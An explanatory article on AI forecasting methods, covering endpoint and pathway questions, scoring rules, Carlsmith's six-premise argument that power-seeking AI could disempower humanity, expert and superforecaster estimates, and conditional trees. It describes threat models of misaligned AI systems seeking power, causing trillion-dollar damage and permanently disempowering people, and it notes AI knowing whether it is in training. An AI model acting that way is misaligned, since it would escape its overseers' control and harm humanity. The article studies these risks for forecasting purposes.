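# Forecasting questions that show which route AI development is taking

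## Why the same forecast can hide different routes to advanced AI

AI forecasting means putting probabilities or dates on future developments in artificial intelligence. Researchers gather forecasts from expert surveys, public platforms where anyone can enter a prediction, and tournaments that rank entrants by accuracy. These forecasts usually target artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), loosely a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) noted that this was also the most common target of earlier forecasts, and that no metric existed for measuring progress toward it.

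An endpoint question is about whether or when a final outcome occurs, regardless of what leads to it. The forecasting platform Metaculus has hosted one since August 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In early 2025, the median forecast from 1,499 forecasters was April 2030. By late October 2025, the median from about 1,800 forecasters was June 2033, according to the listing beside a related question by Anthony (2020).

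The Forecasting Research Institute puts a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

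People whose forecasts agree that closely may still disagree about how general AI will come about. In an earlier survey of the same panel, from late 2025, the two groups' median forecasts for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 were 92 and 86 gigawatts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Panelists' written reasons differed far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenues sharply without any growth in staff. Panelists with these different views could forecast the same capacity and still expect the following years to go very differently.

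Those reasons are free text, which nobody can score. A pathway question is meant to capture the same difference with an answer that can be scored and that distinguishes between rival routes to an outcome.

### How a forecasting question works

Before a loose worry, such as whether AI will soon do its own research, can be forecast, someone has to give it exact wording, a deadline and a source that will be used to decide the answer. Forecasters call this operationalization. An administrator resolves the question when the deadline passes, or sooner if the event happens first. The question is resolvable if the administrator can do this without dispute, from evidence available at the time.

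Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether the event in the question happened. The question of whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not give it fails this test, since nobody has said how to tell such a goal from one they did give it. Metaculus advises writers to replace a vague question with several testable ones. Its own example is the decline of the United States as a world power, which becomes separate questions on the country's GDP ranking, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt.

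The choice of source used to resolve a question matters as much as the wording. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as "no". Reviewers using Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* have to consider whether people will end up forecasting what the source will report more than what will happen.

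General AI is a hard case on both counts. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the Metaculus definition is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other capabilities, and too loose because it omits long projects and original scientific insight. It adds that a system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP instead counts its question as a yes if more than half of the panelists agree that general AI exists. This method, called panel resolution, settles a question by what a named group will later say because no outside record can settle it. It guarantees an answer, but it makes the forecast partly about other people's opinions.

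Forecasts are scored after the question resolves. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability she actually believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the formal definition, under which no forecast G has a higher expected score than F when the outcome is drawn from the distribution F.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, for example, describes a Baseline score that amounts to 100 × (1 + log₂ p) on a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a yes is 80%. If she enters 80%, she gains 68 points on a yes and loses 132 on a no, so her expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or 28. If she enters 90%, she gains 85 or loses 232, and her expected score falls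 to 21. Entering 70% would also lower her expected score, to 24.

The score on a single forecast is mostly luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) introduces its subject through the football forecasting tournaments held by the mathematics department at York, where everyone submits probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. A World Cup has dozens of matches to score, but general AI will arrive at most once.

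### Two forecasters at 40%

Suppose Anna and Ben each give a 40% chance that general AI will arrive by 2035. This distant outcome is the ultimate question, U, which nearer questions should help forecast. An indicator is a nearer event whose occurrence would change the forecast of U. Anna and Ben are both asked about a possible indicator, C, that AI systems will have automated AI research by 2028.

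Each of them needs the probability of the indicator, P(C), and two conditional probabilities: P(U | C), the probability of U if C happens, and P(U | not C), the probability of U if it does not. Anna gives C a 50% chance, and puts general AI at 70% if C happens and 10% if it does not. Ben gives C a 20% chance, and puts general AI at 40% either way.

The law of total probability joins these numbers to the headline forecast. Either C happens or it does not, so the probability of U is the average of the two conditional probabilities, each weighted by the chance of its case:

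P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Anna's forecast is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, and Ben's is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.40. The totals match, but the first product contributes 0.35 to Anna's forecast and only 0.08 to Ben's.

| What happens | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research by 2028, general AI by 2035 | 35% | 8% |
| Automated research by 2028, no general AI by 2035 | 15% | 12% |
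| No automated research by 2028, general AI by 2035 | 5% | 32% |
| Neither | 45% | 48% |

Anna assigns 35 of her 40 percentage points to the route through automated research. So if general AI arrives by 2035, she puts the chance that it came by that route at seven in eight. Ben puts it at one in five.

If AI has automated AI research by 2028, Anna should raise her forecast to 70%, and if it has not, she should lower it to 10%. Ben should stay at 40% whatever he learns about C. Their forecasts will then differ by 30 points, which no one could have predicted from their identical endpoint forecasts. Forecasters call C a crux for Anna, meaning an indicator that a person's view, or a disagreement between people, depends on. For Ben, C has zero value of information, which is how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about U.

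Ben's position is not unusual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that laboratories may need more automation just to maintain the present pace of progress, in which case progress would not accelerate. It also describes the view that hardware, data or missing theory will hold AI back, however much of the research AI does.

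If Anna and Ben answer only the endpoint question and never update their forecasts, they get identical scores in 2035, −32 points each if general AI has arrived and +26 each if it has not. A question on C would give them different scores in 2028. Anna's 50% scores zero either way, while Ben gains 68 points if research is still in human hands and loses 132 if it is not. That result tests only their forecasts of C. Anna's conditional forecast of 70% or 10% can't be tested against the outcome until 2035, but observers can check in 2028 whether she updates as she said she would. If she does not, either other news has reached her in the meantime or the conditional numbers weren't quite what she believed.

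### What decision-makers want from a forecast

A minister who hears 40% from both Anna and Ben can't tell from their forecasts how to prepare. If Anna is right, it is worth tracking how much research the laboratories are handing over to machines and having plans ready for 2028. The minister would learn nothing about 2035 from that tracking if Ben is right.

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of 15 experts what the field should work on, and the panel ranked how to make forecasts that can guide action among the highest priorities. Sarma and colleagues raised the same concern six years later. They write that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how timelines or capabilities would change under different investment,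 strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

They also want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them reassess their plans. One of their examples, which is very close to C, is that planners who assume long timelines would have to think again if AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research. This trigger fits Anna's view, but Ben would keep his forecast at 40% even after the threshold was crossed. That is a reason for a government to find out how many of its advisers think like Ben before it adopts the trigger.

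The RAND review's other proposal is to hold frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because forecasters can build a track record only over that range. LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows how quickly they can learn from such questions. One question was about the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR, which runs the measurement, estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of one new model. Forecasters will not get such feedback on the median forecast of 2050 for general AI for a long time.

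Over longer periods, track records begin to show which forecasters are more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. This helps when weighing a superforecaster's view of 2028. It is weaker evidence about 2035, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, because skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

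Language models drafted most of the RAND review's text from outlines supplied by its human authors, who then checked and revised the drafts. They report catching invented citations and outdated facts. This matters little for the review's recommendations, because it synthesizes existing work without adding new data, and readers can judge the recommendations on their reasoning. Before relying on one of its figures, it would be better to check the original survey.

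### Three formats, two costs

Forecasting researchers have tried three main ways of asking about the route. One is the conditional question, which is about the probability of one event given that another happens, such as general AI by 2035 given automated research by 2028. Pairing it with a second question, for the case where research is not automated by then, gives the two probabilities on which Anna and Ben differ. Only one of the two questions can be scored, because the platform annuls the one whose condition was not met. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives this as one reason why prediction markets have been slow to offer such questions, since they would have to refund the bets on the annulled question.

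He also warns against reading the answers as causal claims. Forecasters might think a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, simply because an already bad economy would help the Democrats win and would then persist. Anna's 70% has the same weakness, because a burst of progress from some other source might produce both automated research and general AI. In that case, slowing the automation would do little to delay general AI.

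Scenario-linked questions start from a written account of how AI might develop. Their author either derives questions from the account or asks forecasters to assume it is true and predict something else. A scenario can combine many conditions that would be tedious to list separately, such as which company leads, how quickly firms adopt the technology and what governments do about it. But each added detail makes the world less likely to match the scenario in full, so someone has to decide what counts as a close enough match.

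A milestone sequence is a set of questions about dated events that together trace one route. Each question can be resolved separately. LEAP's questions on METR's measurement of the length of tasks AI can complete form a very short sequence. The median expert expects 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and 8-hour tasks by 2030. The first results from a sequence come early, and more follow as each date passes. A missed date is harder to interpret, because AI development may be following a different route or the same route more slowly.

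All of these are difficult to resolve, and C is a typical example. It needs a threshold for "automated AI research" and a source to check it against. According to Sarma and colleagues, laboratories hold the most informative data, such as productivity metrics and logs of who or what wrote the code, and much of the public evidence consists of reports by researchers at companies with an incentive to stress AI's contribution. A question writer can instead use a public measure that is easy to check, but it may not capture what Anna's forecast depended on. Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which leaves little time for careful adjudication.

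The other drawback is the extra work for forecasters. Anna had to supply three numbers where the endpoint question needed one. With n yes-or-no indicators, there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, so ten indicators produce 1,024. Alexander thinks it would be crazy to ask people to forecast that many branches, though an AI forecaster could do it for a somewhat larger computing bill. Human panels already work hard on ordinary questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, who run LEAP, report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) a median of 44 minutes per survey and more than 460,000 words of written reasons across the first three surveys.

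### The case for endpoint questions

Endpoint questions still have the advantage of being few, simple and comparable for years. Sarma and colleagues could show that the Metaculus median for general AI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 because the question had stayed open throughout. LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Pathway questions rarely last long enough for such comparisons. Many rely on benchmarks, and leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

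An endpoint forecast also covers routes that are missing from a list of indicators because its writers didn't think of them. A forecaster who expects general AI to come by some unlisted route can still include that expectation in a single number.

Comparing forecasts does depend on keeping the wording the same. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two descriptions sound similar. Even where the wording has stayed the same, as on Metaculus, the series shows a large change of opinion but not which route forecasters had come to expect. Some may have changed their forecasts because they now believe, like Anna, that AI will soon do AI research. Others may share Ben's doubts about that but have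 been impressed by the latest models.

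## Six conditional steps to an AI catastrophe: the Carlsmith forecasts

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, considers whether AI systems with faulty objectives will take power from people and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses six indicators in a row, whereas Anna and Ben's disagreement depended on one. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. The worry starts from the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system that plans ahead has a reason to seek it even if nobody intended that.

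### The premises and their product

Carlsmith forecasts each premise on condition that all the earlier ones hold:

1. **Timelines (65%).** By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They will also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.
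2. **Incentives (80%).** People will have strong incentives to build APS systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
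5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

The product rule of probability turns the six answers into a forecast of the whole route:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

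The rule holds even if the premises are closely related, provided each probability is conditional on everything before it. It also implies how Carlsmith's forecast should change as events unfold. If APS systems become feasible, his 5% should rise to 8%. Strong incentives would then raise it to 10%, a hard alignment problem to 25%, and a trillion dollars of damage to 38%.

He puts the incentives premise at 80% rather than higher mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any one of them being an APS system. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity losing control. He is unsure of all the numbers, and when he used low and high guesses for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

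In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. In a later essay, he explains that his original estimates, 5% overall and 65% on timelines, implied a 92% chance that things would turn out fine once APS systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than those odds would justify. The revised report gives only the new total and leaves the six premises at their 2021 values, so readers can't tell which of them he would now change.

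### How invited reviewers filled in the same chain

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report and published twelve of them, with each reviewer's probabilities. It asked reviewers only for rough probabilities and acknowledged in its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that the claims were "imprecisely operationalized". The overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about AI catastrophe.

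Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave 65%. He and Thorstad almost agreed about timelines, at 77% and 75%, and both put catastrophe at 98%. Their answers on incentives and on high-impact failures were within a factor of five. But Kokotajlo put alignment difficulty at 75% and disempowerment at 95%, while Thorstad put them at 0.1% and 0.5%. The products of their answers differ by a factor of about two million, and those two premises account for a factor of more than 140,000. Debating when advanced AI will arrive would therefore do little to resolve their disagreement.

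Two other reviewers each put the overall risk at 2% but reached that total in nearly opposite ways. They were David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Premise | Wallace | Anonymous engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% | 90% |
| Incentives | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment difficulty | 30% | 80% |
| High-impact failures | 95% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 75% | 90% |
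| Catastrophe | No answer | 70% |
| Overall estimate | 2% | 2% |

Wallace's forecast is low mainly because he doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. The engineer expects them, but thinks that early accidents will prompt corrections before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. If APS systems became feasible, the engineer's answers would imply a risk of about 2.5%, which is close to the original forecast. Wallace's would imply about 17%, if losing power counts as a catastrophe. That figure averages over every possible arrival date before 2070, so he might well give a different one for an arrival next year. Still, news of rapid progress should alarm Wallace much more than the engineer.

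### The superforecasters' version

Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, put the same premises to 21 of them in September 2022, ten of whom were AI experts. Open Philanthropy paid for the work under a $231,000 contract, which also covered questions on when general AI would arrive and whether it would destroy humanity's prospects.

The forecasters first worked alone, giving numbers and writing reviews. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Forecasters made their last updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the median of everyone's final forecasts and the individual answers from the first round. The table compares both rounds with Carlsmith's own numbers. Its reviewer column omits Soares, who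 used a shorter version of the argument, and an anonymous academic who skipped a premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10–90% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1–80% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10–95% | 30% | 25% |
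| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | – | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 0.3% | 1% |

By the final round, the superforecasters' medians multiplied to a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, want to, and find them hard to align, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They were much more optimistic than he was about the next step, so their chance of a trillion dollars of damage comes out at about 10%, close to his 14%. Nearly all the remaining difference is about whether people would regain control after the damage, and how bad it would be if they never did.

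Evidence on how well institutions recover from serious AI failures would help settle the disagreement between the superforecasters' total of 1% and Carlsmith's 5%. Evidence on how capable AI will become or how hard alignment is would help little, although the totals alone might suggest that superforecasters doubt AI will become so capable or think alignment is easy.

Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards the superforecasters'. He writes that their arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and that he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-term questions. He is especially reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he regards as largely a matter of ethics. But replacing the superforecasters' probability for that premise with his 95% would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the gap between their estimate and his would remain.

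### Does multiplying push the answer down?

The best-known objection to a long chain is the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an explainer, begins with Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four. At 50% each, the remaining two stages would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

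The explainer lists three sources of error. Forecasters don't update far enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that an outcome may not need every stage on the list. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages drives the product towards zero. Someone who is unsure of everything and answers 50% at each stage gets 12.5% with three stages and 1.6% with six.

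Soares makes this charge against the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had added an appendix with a three-premise version, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. Soares gave those premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall, and thought even that was too low. He argues that shortening the chain isn't enough, because humanity still survives if any one premise fails. One could equally write a chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

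Carlsmith partly agrees in his replies to Soares. If the first few stages of a forecast come true, he says, whoever picked them probably had some real insight, and confidence in the later ones should rise. He suggests finding the factor that links the stages, such as very rapid growth in AI capabilities, and forecasting it separately. But he notes that some outcomes really do need several things to happen, such as getting hit by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery. The three conditions in the survival chain, however, aren't strictly necessary, because people might live through a shorter preparation period or solve the problem with a mediocre research culture.

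That last reply seems right to me only if the conditions are read strictly, and the same test applies to his own chain.

 A catastrophe could happen without strong incentives, for example, if someone built an APS system out of scientific curiosity.

Good Judgment's survey tested the charge by asking whether the product of each forecaster's six probabilities differed from their direct overall estimate. In the final round, the median direct estimate was 1%, about five times the product of the six medians. In the first round, the product was higher, at 0.9% compared with a median direct estimate of 0.3%. Neither gap is good evidence of bias, because the product of six medians may not match any individual forecaster's view.

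The individual answers are more informative. About a dozen of the 21 gave an overall figure that almost exactly matches the product of their answers to the separate premises, which suggests that they multiplied them. Two of the AI experts gave overall estimates far above their products, at 5% against 0.007% and 15% against 0.4%. Both overall estimates equal the expert's answer on disempowerment, so the two may have answered that premise without assuming the earlier ones. Among the invited reviewers, Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65%, well above the 44% his answers multiply to, and he raised the multiple-stage fallacy himself.

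The explainer quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who recommends never using the method. That goes too far, because a direct estimate can hide the same mistakes. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious example of the fallacy. In his response, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) accepts the narrower complaint that people can misuse the method.

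### When breaking an event up raises its probability

Psychologists have also found a bias in the opposite direction, called the unpacking effect. In the 1990s, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its possible forms separately. For example, death from natural causes seems more likely when someone lists heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

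It doesn't contradict the multiple-stage fallacy, because Carlsmith's premises all have to hold, so their probabilities multiply, while heart disease and cancer are alternatives, so their probabilities add. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* connects the two effects. A forecaster who won't go below 2% for any of ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe ends up with a total of at least 20%, however unlikely each route really is.

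Presenting the six steps as a story can also make the outcome seem more likely than it is. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* uses the example of Kamala Harris becoming president after Joe Biden's removal from office. That can't be more likely than Harris becoming president by any means, though the added detail can make it seem so. Someone who judges the six steps as a whole may therefore overestimate their combined probability, while someone who multiplies the individual probabilities may underestimate it. A difference between the two estimates doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

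### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith's chain needs only six numbers because it covers just one of the 64 possible combinations of answers to the six premises, the one in which every answer is yes. He calls the result a lower bound, since systems that fall short of his APS definition might also seek power, or someone might deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving the wrong people too much power.

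The forecaster Eli Lifland put the probability of all six steps happening at 30%, and of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objects mainly to the framing. He thinks asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe may bias everyone's estimates downwards, because avoiding one disaster leaves people exposed to the next developer's system. He prefers to ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

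The chain also lacks forecasts for cases where a premise fails. Anna gave general AI a 10% chance even without automated research, but Carlsmith's respondents never say how likely they would consider a catastrophe if, say, alignment proved easy. Without that probability, which conditional trees require, nobody can calculate the premise's full value of information.

### Which premises could anyone resolve?

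Carlsmith says he did not word the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. He would welcome more precise versions but warns that too much precision can exclude scenarios that matter.

A panel could probably resolve the timelines step, but its members would have to agree on what counts as planning and strategic awareness. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers for two definitions of strategic awareness. The group also gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of general AI by then. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds differ but questions whether they differ enough to explain the gap. The incentives step would need a measure, perhaps spending on APS systems, and a level that counts as strong.

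The alignment difficulty premise is harder to resolve, because it compares the effort of building two kinds of system, and developers may not know which kind they have. The high-impact failures premise has the clearest threshold, $1 trillion in damage. Economists could estimate whether damage had passed that amount, but someone would still have to show that an AI system's power-seeking caused it, rather than an accident or a human criminal. A "no" on disempowerment would be easy to confirm in 2070, but a "yes" would require proof that humans had lost power permanently, and they might no longer be running forecasting platforms by then. No evidence could settle the catastrophe premise for people who disagree about what makes a future valuable.

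The premises are also conditional, so a forecasting platform would annul the question on each one if an earlier premise failed. On the superforecasters' medians, the forecasts on high-impact failures would have a 42% chance of being scored, those on disempowerment about 10%, and those on catastrophe 0.5%. These are the three premises on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Carlsmith, so the forecasts that matter most to the disagreement are the least likely to be scored.

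One way around this is to look for narrower claims that researchers can test long before 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to such claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Testing this would help with the disagreement between Thorstad and Kokotajlo only if they had first said how much the result would change their forecasts.

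## Conditional trees: asking experts which events would change their minds

Carlsmith chose his six premises himself, and everyone else could only assign probabilities to them. In a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts to name the events that would change their minds about AI risk. Its researchers turned those events into forecasting questions and estimated how much forecasters expected to learn from each answer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results.

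A conditional tree is a diagram of indicators leading to an ultimate question. It splits at each indicator into a yes branch and a no branch, and shows how likely each branch is and the forecast at the end of it. It therefore includes the forecast for cases where an indicator fails, which Carlsmith's chain leaves out. The study's ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that the world's population falls below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. This is narrower than Carlsmith's catastrophe because it excludes a world where people survive but have permanently lost power.

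### An hour with each expert

Three of the researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. They wanted a mix of high and low estimates of the risk of extinction, but they found the experts through their funders and their own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in an earlier tournament on existential risk had given 3%. The researchers chose the three superforecasters, all with estimates below 10%, to bring in some sceptical views.

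After a short explanation of conditional trees, the interviewee gave a probability of extinction, the ultimate question. The interviewer then asked what could happen by 2030 that would raise it most. The interviewee had to think the event at least 10% likely, either outright or given the earlier events in the tree. After five or ten minutes of brainstorming, the interviewer read the ideas back, and the interviewee picked the best one or joined several with "and" or "or". The interviewee then gave a new probability of extinction, supposing that the event had happened. They repeated these steps for 2050 and 2070, looking for stronger and stronger signs of danger.

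The researchers soon found that these dates were too late for people who expected advanced AI within a few years, so they let interviewees choose their own dates. If someone started with a very high estimate, the interviewer sometimes asked instead for reassuring events. Anyone whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions would receive $1,000, though the interviewers did not explain how they would measure value.

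McCaslin and colleagues report several problems with the interviews. Interviewers often ran out of time. Some interviewees, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and their ideas were sometimes impossible to turn into questions. Despite the 10% rule, people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, which the researchers regret, so they couldn't check the suggestions against the rule. Still, several experts said the format had made them think in new ways. On average, the events they chose would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by about 1.9, which is modest given that they were trying to name the most alarming thing that could plausibly happen.

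### What an expert's worry gains and loses as a question

A team of eight then turned the experts' ideas into resolvable questions. One person drafted several versions of each question, the others criticised them, and whoever had interviewed the expert chose the final version. The team considered how much of the original idea a version captured, how it might resolve wrongly in either direction, how practical it was to resolve, and how much a forecaster had to keep in mind. They also adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions that made an answer almost certain in advance.

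The institute counts 75 questions. The published list leaves 15 of them without finished wording, three because they were too similar to others.

The question that came top for 2030 shows how much the writers could change. One interviewee had suggested a warning shot, an alarming incident that reveals a larger danger. AI would lock many people out of control of their own lives in some important administrative area, as if it had put them on a blacklist. This would cause significant harm, and the response would be inadequate. The writers called their version an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves as a yes if AI systems do at least one of these things by 2030:

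- keep at least 1% of a country's people from their financial assets for a year, or freeze assets worth at least 0.5% of its GDP for that long
- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months, through travel bans or by revoking documents such as driving licences
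- restrict access to all or part of the internet for more than 10% of a country's people for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain types or areas of housing or employment for a year

The question now gives the forecaster a deadline, a scale and some points of comparison, including the share of voting-age Americans who cannot vote because of felony convictions (about 2.5%) and the number of people in the US who were on the No Fly List in 2016 (81,000).

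But the final question leaves out the interviewee's condition that the response be inadequate, so it also covers cases where governments act. A warning shot can change a forecast in either direction, because it suggests that AI is dangerous but may also frighten governments into acting. One of the eight superforecasters who later rated the question said that a yes would lower their estimate of extinction risk.

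The question also doesn't require the AI to act against its owners' wishes. A government could trigger it by using AI to strike its opponents off the electoral roll. AI age checks that kept children off social media might trigger it too, if they shut out more than 10% of a country's people. The question doesn't specify when an AI system is "responsible" for a decision that software recommends and an official signs.

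The institute later posted the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, as *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* This version also requires that credible sources report the event. A commenter objects that the criteria are far from what most people would take "administrative disempowerment" to mean, which is something more like an AI taking over a national government. In late 2025, the market gave the event a 34% chance, but only five people had traded. In the study, the superforecasters had averaged 16% and the experts 37%.

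Another question from the same interviewee, about mass deaths, keeps the inadequate response. It resolves yes only if AI kills more than a million people by 2050 and a panel finds that nobody in control of it intended the deaths. Within two years, a panel must also judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. This question stays close to the original worry, but the panel would have to estimate a small change in a probability that nobody can measure.

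Some finished questions were no longer about the subject the interviewee had suggested. One interviewee suggested AI systems that help to develop AI systems, which is close to the indicator that Anna and Ben disagreed about. The finished question resolves yes if two of three conditions are met by its 2026 deadline: AI alone writes three review articles in reasonably well-ranked journals, AI alone writes three commercial apps, and most leading mechanical engineers say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI. Laboratories could automate most of their AI research without meeting these conditions, which could also be met without any such automation.

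### Measuring what an answer is worth

With 75 candidate questions, the researchers needed a way to compare them. They used value of information (VOI), which combines how likely an event is with how much it would change the forecast of the ultimate question. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no question, if the forecast moves from p to q, the divergence is

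KL(q ‖ p) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

VOI is the average of this over the two possible answers to the indicator, each weighted by its probability:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U))

Suppose a forecaster gives the ultimate question a 10% chance and an indicator a 20% chance. She would raise her forecast on the ultimate question to 30% if the indicator happened and lower it to 5% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The divergence is 0.222 bits if the indicator happens and 0.024 bits if it does not, so VOI is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or 0.064 bits.

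Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, gives the same result in a more intuitive way. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

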